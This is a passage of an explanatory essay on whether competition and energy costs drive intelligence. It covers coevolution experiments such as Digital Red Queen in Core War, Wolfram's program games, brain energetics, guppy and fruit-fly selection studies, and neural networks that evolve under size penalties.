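Competition also stops improving agents when one side gets too far ahead. If every agent on the weaker side loses every game, they all have the same score, so selection can't favour the better ones. The same is true of the stronger side, whose agents all win. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) notes that this is more likely when the game favours one side. This may also have happened to the species in Sims's runs that never found an answer to their opponents. One group of researchers tried rewarding agents whose opponents got a wide range of scores against them, but these agents were rarely much of a challenge.

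Agents can also specialise too much in beating their current rivals. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes agents that learn to beat only some of their opponents, and lineages that lose the ability to beat opponents they once beat.

All these failures can occur while agents keep winning, so researchers need other measures of progress. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes progress against current, earlier and new opponents. It reports that no coevolution experiment had yet shown long-term progress that held up against new opponents.

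In 1997 the computer scientists Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a partial remedy, a "hall of fame" of past champions that agents must face along with their current rivals. In rock-paper-scissors this would only slow the cycle, because no move beats both of the others. It helps more in games where some strategies do well against most others, because agents can no longer succeed by beating only the latest champion. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) adds that when one side is far ahead, it also helps to keep such an archive or to test agents against fixed opponents, such as standard poker strategies.

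### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, a team from MIT and the company Sakana AI, tried this remedy in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) on programs that fight for control of a computer's memory. The title refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists speak of Red Queen dynamics when a species must keep adapting just to keep up with rivals that are also adapting.

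The programs play Core War, a game from 1984. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. Any program can overwrite any cell, including its own code and its opponents'. The DAT instruction stops any process that executes it, so programs attack by writing it where an opponent will execute it. Some scatter these "bombs" through memory, some search for opponents first, and some survive by copying themselves, as Tierra's programs did.

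At each step, the surviving programs share a fixed number of points. A battle between two programs has 2 points in total. If one is knocked out halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the winner gets 1.5. A program therefore scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating the others sooner.

Digital Red Queen works in rounds:

1. Start with one program, which a person or a language model has written.
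2. Evolve a new program that scores as highly as possible in battles against all the earlier champions together.
3. Add the new program to the champions, leave the older ones as they are, and go back to step 2.

Within each round, the system keeps an archive of programs in a grid. A program's place on the grid depends on how many processes it starts and how much of the memory it uses, and each square holds only the best program of its kind. The system picks a program from the grid at random, mutates it and tests the offspring in 20 battles from random starting positions. The offspring replaces the program in its square if it scores higher. When Kumar and colleagues reduced the grid to a single square, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, mediocre programs can lead to good ones if the search keeps them.

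A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, writes the mutations. It is given a short manual for Core War's programming language and a program to improve, but not the program's battle results. Larger models did not do significantly better in early tests, whereas AlphaEvolve had benefited from a stronger model.

The team first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 mutations per round. Of these human programs, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, though each had an evolved program aimed specifically at it. On average, a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs, or about 82. Evolution still helped, since programs that the language model wrote without it beat only 1.7% on average.

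Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that had played no part in selecting them. The share that a champion could beat or tie with rose over the rounds. One program the team chose as an example beat 80% and tied with another 4%. Earlier coevolution experiments had failed to show this kind of progress against new opponents over the long term.

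Programs became more general over the rounds whether they faced up to ten past champions or only the latest one, so the archive of past champions does not fully explain that progress. This is possibly because every round started with all the earlier champions in its grid, so even a program that fought only the latest one could inherit useful code from the rest. Cycles in which program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A were 77% less common when programs faced up to ten past champions.

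Keeping past champions as opponents also slows the arms race. The newest champion makes up half the opposition in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10, so the task changes less each round. As expected, the programs' behaviour changed more slowly as the rounds went on.

Champions from independent runs also grew more alike in how they played, increasingly doing well and badly against the same human programs, even though their code stayed as varied as before. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, the company's own account of the work, compares this with spiders and snakes, which evolved venom separately. The effect was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs. If it continued, it would suggest that Core War has one good all-round style of play, and that competition is converging on it rather than producing new strategies forever.

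The earlier champions didn't evolve in response to newer ones, so this contest was simpler than the one between Sims's species. As a next step, Sakana AI suggests letting many programs evolve at the same time.

### Do winners become more complex?

An arms race might favour either increasingly elaborate programs or a simple trick. In Core War, a short program is harder for opponents to find and hit, but it has fewer instructions for carrying out a strategy, according to the industry magazine Game Developer.

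In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) looked for a more general answer by testing every possible program of certain very simple kinds. In the main game, two players repeatedly choose one of two actions. One player gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the reverse holds for the other player.

Many of the players were finite state machines. Each has a few internal states. Its current state determines its action, and its opponent's last action determines its next state. There are 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three. Wolfram estimated the complexity of a machine's play by how much a computer could compress the record of it. Among the three-state machines, complexity was not strongly related to success.

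Wolfram also tested cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour based on their neighbours' colours. The most successful ones usually played in simple ways. *Games between programs*, an earlier note from Wolfram Science, reported the same pattern.

Larger machines did have an advantage:

| Machine | Average score per step against the two-state machines |
|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | 0.15 |
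| Best three-state machine | 0.59 |
| A four-state machine that Wolfram evolved | 0.62 |
| A ten-state machine that Wolfram evolved | 1 (the maximum) |

Some of this advantage may come from having more machines to choose from. The ten-state machine won by using different groups of its states against different opponents, so it had something like a separate trick for each. These tricks also had some use against the three-state machines, which it had not evolved to beat but against which it averaged 0.60. When Wolfram evolved two machines against each other, changing each in turn, the lead passed back and forth.

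How well a strategy does also depends on who else is playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament of submitted programs, the winner was "tit-for-tat", which copies its opponent's last move. Against all the two-state machines, tit-for-tat came well down the ranking. The best machine cooperated until its opponent first betrayed it, then never cooperated again.

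Wolfram concludes that competition sometimes produces simple winners and sometimes complicated ones, and that usually the only way to find out which is to run the contest. His result is limited because these games leave little room for clever strategies. In the matching game, for example, no strategy can gain on average against an opponent that chooses at random. Still, the result gives us reason not to assume that competition makes programs more complex, let alone more intelligent.

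### Whether the skills carry over

The later champions of Digital Red Queen could beat programs they had never faced, but they were still playing Core War. Hide-and-seek provides better evidence about other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave their trained hide-and-seek agents some further training on each of five tests in the same kind of simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from an untrained network and agents first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

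| Test | Effect of having learned hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Remember how many boxes went out of sight on each side | Slightly worse than learning from unfamiliar situations |
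| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as an untrained network, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of the network to be reused. They suspect the gains on the other tests came from the network's general ways of representing the world rather than from particular skills.

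Later stages of the arms race improved only some abilities. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning. Agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as later ones at the building tasks. In the first stage, agents were best at keeping track of hidden boxes, but they then lost that ability.

Skill at working alone also doesn't always carry over to groups. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) evolved agents to follow chemical trails on their own. Groups of agents did worse in later stages of evolution, even though each agent still did well alone.

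Contests may be more useful to an agent that already has broad abilities. Kumar and colleagues cite seven recent projects that used self-play to improve language models, including one that had the models play competitive games to try to improve their reasoning. Those models had learned much from human writing beforehand, so the games did not have to teach them everything.

Competition has so far made agents that start from scratch better at the contest itself, and sometimes at facing unfamiliar opponents, but it has taught them little that helps with other tasks. A contest that called for a wider range of skills might produce more general ability. Biologists who think rivalry between people drove the growth of the human brain are thinking of a contest that included hunting, toolmaking, alliances and persuasion, while a hider in hide-and-seek has only boxes, ramps and walls to work with.

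## What large brains cost animals

Even in a contest that rewards intelligence, a better brain helps an animal only if the animal can feed it. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts its needs at about 400 kilocalories a day. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the brain's power is

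400 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 19 watts

which researchers usually round to 20. Measurements of oxygen give a slightly lower figure. According to *Synapses*, the brain takes 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that a resting adult consumes each minute. A litre of oxygen releases about 20 kilojoules, so the brain runs on about 16 watts and the whole body on about 83. Skeletal muscle uses as much oxygen at rest as the brain does, but weighs twenty times as much.

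The brain uses a smaller share of the body's energy in other animals than in humans. The share is 9 to 13% in chimpanzees, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and 8% in mice, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*. A mouse's brain is about as large a fraction of its body as a human's, but the rest of a mouse's body burns much more energy per gram than the rest of a human's.

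An animal saves little energy by thinking less. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. Larger brains also use about as much energy per neuron as smaller ones. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates and found that energy use per neuron varied by only 40%. A brain with twice as many neurons therefore needs about twice as much energy, just as a simple artificial network with twice as many weights needs twice as many operations per step.

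### Slow growth, difficult birth and long dependence

The energy problem is worst in childhood. A newborn's brain weighs about 400 grams and uses about 120 kilocalories a day, or 6 watts. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports that this is 75% of the baby's energy intake. The head is already large enough to make human birth slow and dangerous, and the brain still has to more than triple in weight.

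Most human brain growth happens in the first ten years of life. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes the proposal that this fast growth uses so much energy that it delays the growth of the body. In other apes, brain growth doesn't take such priority. Human children therefore stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer, and other people have to feed them. A young animal cannot easily feed its own brain, because the brain uses energy for years before it is developed enough to help the animal find much food. Van Schaik, Song and their co-authors (2023) argue that large brains therefore evolved mainly in animals whose parents provide for them for a long time.

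### The break-even rule

Freiberger (2012), in *Does it pay to be clever?*, points out that evolution tends to favour solutions that use few resources, which makes the human brain a puzzle. Generally, a mutation that enlarges the brain spreads only if the extra food or safety it brings adds more surviving offspring than growing and maintaining the larger brain takes away. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* likewise states that the resources a larger brain uses are justified only when there is enough selection for better cognition.

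*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses an upkeep of 313 megajoules per kilogram of brain per year, about ten times the figure for ordinary body tissue. At that rate, another 100 grams of brain would need about 20 kilocalories a day. Suppose the first extra 100 grams helps a forager find 50 more kilocalories a day, the next 100 grams adds 30, and the next adds 15. The first two additions supply more energy than they use and the third doesn't, so selection stops favoring a larger brain after the second, even though the third would have made the animal cleverer.

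Survival matters too, because an animal that lives longer has more time to breed. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals cope with changing environments. Daniel Sol and colleagues found some support for this in 2007, when they showed that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild.

### Where the energy comes from

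In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis. People use about as much energy at rest as expected for a mammal their size, so the energy for a larger brain must have come from another organ. Aiello and Wheeler calculated that the human brain is about 850 grams heavier than expected for a primate of that size, and the gut about 780 grams lighter. Gut and brain use similar amounts of energy per gram, so the two differences roughly cancel. A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, so they linked the growth of the brain to a richer diet.

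The trade-off did not hold across mammals in general. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared organ weights from 100 species, 23 of them primates, adjusting for body size and fat. In species with larger brains, neither the gut nor any other organ that uses a lot of energy was smaller.

Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a wider version, the expensive brain hypothesis, in which a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less of it elsewhere, whether on digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Humans seem to have done both, since they use more energy than the great apes and grow more slowly. This version fits the evidence better, but it is harder to refute, because an energy saving almost anywhere in the body would support it.

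### Breeding guppies for brain size

Breeding experiments, unlike comparisons between species, can show whether a larger brain causes the costs that go with it. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred guppies for large and small brains relative to their bodies.

The researchers began with three separate populations, each with 75 pairs of fish. A fish's brain can only be weighed after its death, so they let each pair breed at least twice before killing and dissecting it. In each population, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains founded one line, and the offspring of the 15 with the smallest founded another. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

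The researchers then gave females a counting test. A fish saw a card with two symbols at one end of its tank and a card with four at the other, and always found food beside the same number. The two large symbols covered the same total area as the four small ones, so the fish could not tell the cards apart by area. When the researchers later showed the cards without food, the large-brained females swam to the correct card first more often than the small-brained ones.

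The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and about 19% fewer offspring. If that shortfall lasted for life, they would have to leave about 23% more offspring some other way, such as by living longer, to offset it (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). Kotrschal (2015) later found that large-brained females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks and did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

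The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted the learning result, suggesting that large-brained fish might be hungrier or might simply prefer four symbols to two. In reply, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reported that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference, and that large-brained females were no keener to eat. The appetite test covered only 24 fish, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

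Later tests suggest that a larger brain helps with some kinds of learning and not others. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that large-brained males were better at learning their way to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test of 96 females from the seventh generation in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size made no difference to how they learned. By the fifth generation, the gap between the lines had widened to 15% in brain size and 12% in number of neurons.

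A larger brain can also help a fish stay alive, as the break-even rule requires. According to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones when they lived with a predator, but large-brained males had no such advantage. A larger brain's benefits can therefore outweigh its drawbacks for one sex but not the other.

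Leslie Aiello welcomed the guppy experiment but warned against generalizing from it to other species, which may make different trade-offs to support their brains (National Geographic, *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*). Wilcox notes in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons among primates do not support a trade-off between gut and brain.

### Fruit flies that learn well and compete badly

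Learning can have drawbacks for an animal even without a visibly larger brain. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies choose between orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without the quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered the bad taste therefore left more offspring, and over generations the populations became better at learning.

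Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then tested how well the larvae of these flies competed for scarce food. Larvae from the populations bred for learning consistently did worse than larvae from unselected populations, whether or not they had anything to learn. This complicates the hope that competition will produce intelligence, because a contest for food among these larvae would favour the poorer learners.

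Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred to learn well lived about 15% shorter lives than ordinary flies. Flies bred for long life, in turn, learned almost 40% less well when young. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is unlikely to be a chance side effect of the breeding.

The cost varies, though. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. The only sign of a cost was that their learning slowly declined once the breeders stopped selecting for it.

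### Rivalry between people

Many biologists think the large human brain was worth its drawbacks because people had to outwit one another. In a 2005 version of this view, Flinn, Geary and Ward proposed that once people had largely overcome predators and other natural dangers, their most serious rivals were other people. Someone who was slightly better at forming alliances, planning attacks or detecting lies would have had more surviving children, and each improvement would have raised the standard for everybody else.

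The evidence has come mostly from comparisons among living primates. Species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, but this may be because large brains make large groups possible. The results also depend on the analysis. DeCasien, Williams and Higham found in 2017 that diet predicted brain size and social life did not, while Grabowski and colleagues found in 2023 that both mattered.

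González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get past correlations by simulating the energy budget of an ancestral woman. Their model works as follows:

1. She divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her genes set the division at each age.
2. Her brain spends part of its energy on learning and remembering skills.
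3. Her skills, and those of the people around her, determine how much energy she obtains.
4. Evolution settles on a pattern of growth that no alternative can beat.

The skills meet four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner tried every mixture of the four and looked for the one that produced an adult brain and body closest to those of modern women.

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match | Effect on brain size of having more of it and fewer ecological challenges |
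|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | – |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between groups | Two people against two others | 10% | Usually smaller |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting one other person | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays off |

These figures are shares of the challenges people faced, not of how much each type of challenge contributed to the brain's growth. In the model's best match, only ecological challenges increase brain size. Cooperation decreases it because people can rely on a partner's skills and need less brain tissue of their own. With ecological challenges alone, the model produces brains about as large as those of Neanderthals, which were larger than ours.

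In the model, competition could start an arms race, but the race did not end in a stable large brain. When rivals were very clever, obtaining energy became so difficult that a larger brain no longer brought a net benefit, and women did better by having children early. Brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed. When competition between individuals did produce larger brains, the accompanying bodies were too small to be human.

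For human-sized brains to evolve, skilled people also still had to gain a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since people can keep learning from what others have worked out.

### How far to trust the model

The model's close match to modern humans is less impressive than it sounds. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that 12 of the model's 26 parameters come directly from measurements. The researchers chose the shares of the four challenges, which amount to three free numbers, to match only two values, adult brain mass and body mass. The model also gets the timing of childhood and adolescence roughly right, but the researchers had adjusted five other parameters by hand to fit how people grow.

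The model's results don't always match the fossil record. In the model, *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct relative of ours, reaches its full brain size within about 1.1 million years of a starting point like the early species *Homo habilis*, while the fossil record suggests it took about twice as long. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

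The model's omissions are a bigger problem when using it to judge the arms-race view. In the model, skills only help a woman obtain energy, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed. She can't use her wits to escape a murderer, protect a child or win a better mate, which are the benefits that intelligence is supposed to bring in a rivalry. The model is good evidence that contests over food would not have produced the human brain, but much weaker evidence about contests over power, status and mates.

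González-Forero later revised the explanation but kept the shares. Survival is fixed in the model, so only fertility directly affects a woman's fitness, and her fertility depends on the number of egg-bearing follicles in her ovaries. Selection therefore never acts directly on brain size. Larger brains evolve because, in a demanding environment with culture, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to leave a woman with more follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility.

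That result follows from how the model defines fitness, as they partly acknowledge, and it does not overturn the break-even rule. A brain that used more energy than it helped to obtain would still tend to leave less for reproduction. The revision is that evolution can overshoot the best brain size. By the end of the simulation, a slightly smaller brain would have slightly increased fitness, but the available mutations could not produce one without changing other things as well.

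Under the conditions that led to modern humans, a population whose ancestors had small bodies lost its brains entirely. Evolving a large brain may therefore depend on luck as well as on having the right problems to solve.

### Intelligence and the survival of species

A brain can benefit an animal and still be bad for its species. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good long-term survival strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years with little change, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Mass extinctions tended to spare small animals with flexible diets rather than clever ones. In less than a century, people have invented several ways to wipe themselves out, something Klotz says no other survival strategy has led to.

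The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. They are a whole group of species, most of them extinct, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and mammal species typically last only about a million years. Klotz also picked simple lineages that survived. Far more died out, and a proper test would count those too.

We can learn little about general intelligence from the mass extinctions, because no animal had it at the time. Klotz concedes that a species able to see an asteroid coming might fare differently.

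A milder claim has better evidence. Klotz cites a 2016 study in which Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Species that breed slowly take longer to recover from losses. The break-even rule includes these same disadvantages. But people are the main danger to such mammals today, so the finding also shows what can happen to a fairly intelligent species when it meets a much more intelligent one.

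A population can also destroy itself without intelligence, as the Harvard agents did when they used up the biomass in their sea. People could do unusually large-scale damage, and the danger of nuclear war is real regardless of how long horseshoe crabs have survived. It is also too early to count *Homo sapiens* as a failure.

Klotz concludes that even a well-aligned general AI, one that shares human goals, would inherit the habit of creating dangers it can't control. That may be true, but the claim needs evidence about AI, since a single species 300,000 years old can't establish a general law. Even if Klotz is right, the argument gives no reason to think intelligence would fail to evolve, because natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring now, including those that may later harm the species.

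### Which costs a computer shares

Computers also need energy to run, and they need more of it than brains do. An H100 processor is about as fast as the usual estimate for a human brain, but it draws about 700 watts, or 35 times as much power. However, engineers can switch a processor off when they don't need it, while an animal has to feed its brain day and night.

Human brains and artificial neural networks both take a lot of resources to develop, but every child has to build and train a new brain, while a developer can copy a trained network in minutes. An evolutionary algorithm loses some of this advantage if offspring inherit only the genome and not what their parents learned, as in Polyworld.

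Neither birth nor a trade-off with gut size limits how large an artificial network can be. Its electricity comes from outside, so it doesn't have to find its own energy while it is still learning. But just as larger-brained guppies had fewer offspring, a fixed computing budget allows fewer networks if they are larger.

A programmer can choose whether to apply the break-even rule to artificial networks. An animal with an oversized brain goes hungry, but whoever runs the experiment pays for the electricity that an oversized network uses. Unless the program subtracts energy use from the network's fitness, as Polyworld could, a larger network can spread even when the improvement is worth far less than the energy it uses.

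## Artificial neural networks that pay for their size

Programs and networks often grow as they evolve, even when the extra parts do nothing useful. *neat Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2016) defines this growth, called bloat, as an increase in average size without a matching increase in fitness. Larger programs take longer to test and are harder to understand, so some experimenters reduce an agent's fitness score for each part it has, much as Polyworld's neurons used up energy.

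### Why networks grow without a charge

At any level of fitness, there are far more large programs than small ones. Programs that calculate x + 1, x + 1 + 0 and x + 1 + 0 + 0 all get the same score, so a search that selects only for score is likely to end up with a longer version.

Mutation can also make networks larger. The Cape Town experiments described below use NEAT, a neuroevolution method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Trujillo and colleagues point out that in the original version, offspring are always at least as large as their parents.

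Some researchers think NEAT doesn't need a penalty for network size. It groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) argues that this prevents bloat, because a species of small networks survives for as long as its fitness is competitive. Trujillo and colleagues found that whether grouping prevents bloat depends on NEAT's settings. On two small logic problems, standard NEAT drifted towards larger networks, but the drift stopped when they protected every species and gave new networks a better chance of surviving.

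Bloat also seems milder when a language model writes the mutations. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In the median run, the best program grew to 1.33 times its starting length on mathematical tasks and stayed about the same length on programming contests. However, the runs lasted only 100 rounds, and the models wasted work in another way, since about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

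Networks can shrink even when their size isn't penalized. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), selection for accurate forecasts alone reduced the total cost of a network's connections. Networks therefore often grow as they evolve, but not always, and an experimenter has to check how much of the growth comes from the mutations.

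### Foraging through one to four seasons

*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* directly tests the effect of an energy penalty on network size. Sian Heesom-Green, Jonathan Shock and Geoff Nitschke, of the University of Cape Town, evolved agents that forage on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The grid always holds ten edible items and ten poisonous ones, which differ in colour. An agent sees the colours of the 9-by-9 block of cells around it, and at each step it moves or eats. Eating an edible item adds 1 to its energy, and eating a poisonous one subtracts 1.

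Each trial lasted 100 steps, which the team divided into one, two, three or four seasons with different food colours. Each agent first practised for 1,000 trials, using reinforcement learning to adjust its network. Its fitness was its average score over another 100 trials. The best 15 of the 150 agents then bred, and their offspring inherited the layout and starting weights of their parents' networks but nothing the parents had learned. The team ran this process for 400 generations, 20 times for each number of seasons, both with and without a penalty for network size.

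A network's size is its number of connections plus its number of neurons, leaving out the inputs. At the start, 243 inputs feed one neuron, which feeds five outputs. This makes 248 connections and 6 neurons, or 254 parts. With the charge switched on, each step uses

energy = 0.01 × current size / 254

A network that keeps its starting size therefore uses 1 unit of energy per trial. If it doubles to 508 parts, it uses 2, so the agent has to find one more edible item per trial to keep the same fitness. A single extra connection adds about 0.004 units, so the agent has to find one more item every 254 trials to make up for it. Without the charge for size, every network uses 1 unit per trial.

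| Seasons | Growth trend without the charge | Growth trend with the charge | Food per trial with the charge, compared with one season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | – |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.5 items fewer |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 2.0 items fewer |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3.6 items fewer |

The growth trend is the correlation between a network's generation and its size, where 1 would mean that size never stopped rising. Without the charge, networks grew in all four worlds, and the number of seasons did not significantly affect their final size. Mutation may explain much of this growth, because it often added neurons but never deleted one directly.

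When networks were penalized for their size, more seasons led to smaller networks (a correlation of about −0.43). In the four-season world, the networks grew for roughly 150 generations and then shrank.

The penalty for size made networks smaller in every world, but the agents gathered about as much food as those without the penalty. Some of the extra growth in the unpenalized networks was therefore probably waste, though twenty runs may have been too few to detect a small loss of performance.

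The team thinks seasons have this effect because agents in changing worlds find less food and so can't support a large network, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts. In their statistical analysis, each extra item of food was associated with about 14.5 more network parts. Agents found 3.56 fewer items with four seasons than with one, which corresponds to about 52 fewer parts (3.56 × 14.5). The study reports an effect of 102 parts, but that is the sum of the differences for two, three and four seasons.

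The explanation doesn't quite fit the rules of the simulation. No agent could starve, since every trial lasted 100 steps however little the agent ate. If all the agents in a world found three fewer items, the same 15 would still breed. As in the break-even rule for animals, selection depends on how much *extra* food the extra parts bring in. The more likely reason is therefore that extra neurons were less useful in the seasonal worlds. The analysis also doesn't rule out that smaller networks caused the poorer foraging.

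The team also checked whether the charge led to better wiring. They gave each network a score,

N = smaller of M and E / larger of M and E

where M measures how far the network divides into separate clusters and E how short the paths across it are. A network with an M of 0.3 and an E of 0.6 scores 0.5. A high score means that the network balances specialised groups with communication between them. The charge lowered this score in three of the four worlds. To find out why, the team ran evolution again with random fitness values, and networks of a given size mostly got similar scores to those that had evolved to forage. The charge therefore produced networks with fewer parts, but there is no sign that it produced cleverer arrangements of them. These networks had no feedback connections, which probably left little room for any.

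### Networks that start in a stable world

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, changing seasons should have favoured larger networks, but they favoured smaller ones. However, the seasons in this experiment were an easy kind of change, because they always came in the same order and each colour stayed either edible or poisonous throughout a run. Agents in the four-season world had more colours to learn, but they never had to relearn whether a colour was edible.

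*Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026), a follow-up, provides a better test. It used a smaller grid and the same kind of charge, and ran evolution for 1,100 generations. In half the experiments, each new season brought randomly chosen food colours, so agents had to relearn what was safe to eat. They learned during their lives by a rule that strengthens recently active connections when the reward is better than usual and weakens them when it is worse.

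Some populations lived with four seasons from the start. Others began in a stable world with one season and then moved to four, either suddenly or by going through two and then three. All had reached four seasons by generation 300.

| Seasons | History | Final size, compared with four seasons throughout | Food gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Sudden change | Larger | No significant difference |
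| Predictable | Gradual change | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Unpredictable | Sudden change | Larger | More |
| Unpredictable | Gradual change | Larger | More |

Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that large networks evolve in stable worlds, where food is easier to get, and then prove useful in changing ones, but it would be more accurate to say that networks kept their size in the stable world and shrank in the changing ones. The correlation between generation and size in the stable world was 0.037, compared with 0.46 in the one-season world of the earlier experiment. The 0.037 correlation is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in size. In the changing worlds the correlation was negative.

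It's also unclear whether the larger networks helped because of their size. The populations that started in a stable world had up to 300 generations to evolve basic foraging before the task became hard, much as POET's walkers learned on easier courses first. They may have evolved better starting weights or learning rates as well as larger networks. The experiment did not separate these effects, which could have been done by, for example, trimming the larger networks to the size of the others and testing them again.

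The follow-up gives some support to the idea that large brains help animals cope with change, at least when the change is unpredictable. But both experiments count against the claim that large brains evolved for this reason. Birds may show the same pattern. Heesom-Green and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, in which larger brains typically evolved before birds spread into more variable habitats.

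However, neither simulation comes close to refuting the hypothesis for animals. A cognitive buffer is supposed to keep an animal alive through a bad season, but these agents could not die. An agent that ate well in three seasons and nothing in the fourth could get the same fitness as one that ate moderately in all four, whereas a real animal might not survive the fourth season.

### Paying for neurons in games of cooperation

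The Cape Town agents foraged alone, so they had nobody to outwit. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, charged networks for their neurons in a social setting. They had populations of 50 networks play one of two games, in which each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect:

| Payoff to a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
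| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 7 | 8 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 2 |

In the snowdrift game, a player is better off cooperating alone than if nobody cooperates, like a driver who would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck. Some cooperation therefore survives even if players meet only once, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

Each network received both players' payoffs from the last round and calculated a probability of cooperating. It could have up to ten neurons that did calculations and ten more that stored earlier values, which gave it a memory. A network with none of these always cooperated or always defected. Every player met every other, and its fitness was

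fitness = average payoff per round − penalty for number of neurons

McNally and colleagues ran ten populations for each game, for 50,000 generations each. In every generation, they measured whether networks with more neurons had higher fitness after the penalty for size. Larger networks had the greatest advantage when cooperation was just starting to rise above the level expected in a single round.

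A simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose a fraction p of players cooperate with one another but defect against anyone who defects, while the rest always defect. In long games, the defectors average about 2 per round, and the conditional cooperators average

6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p

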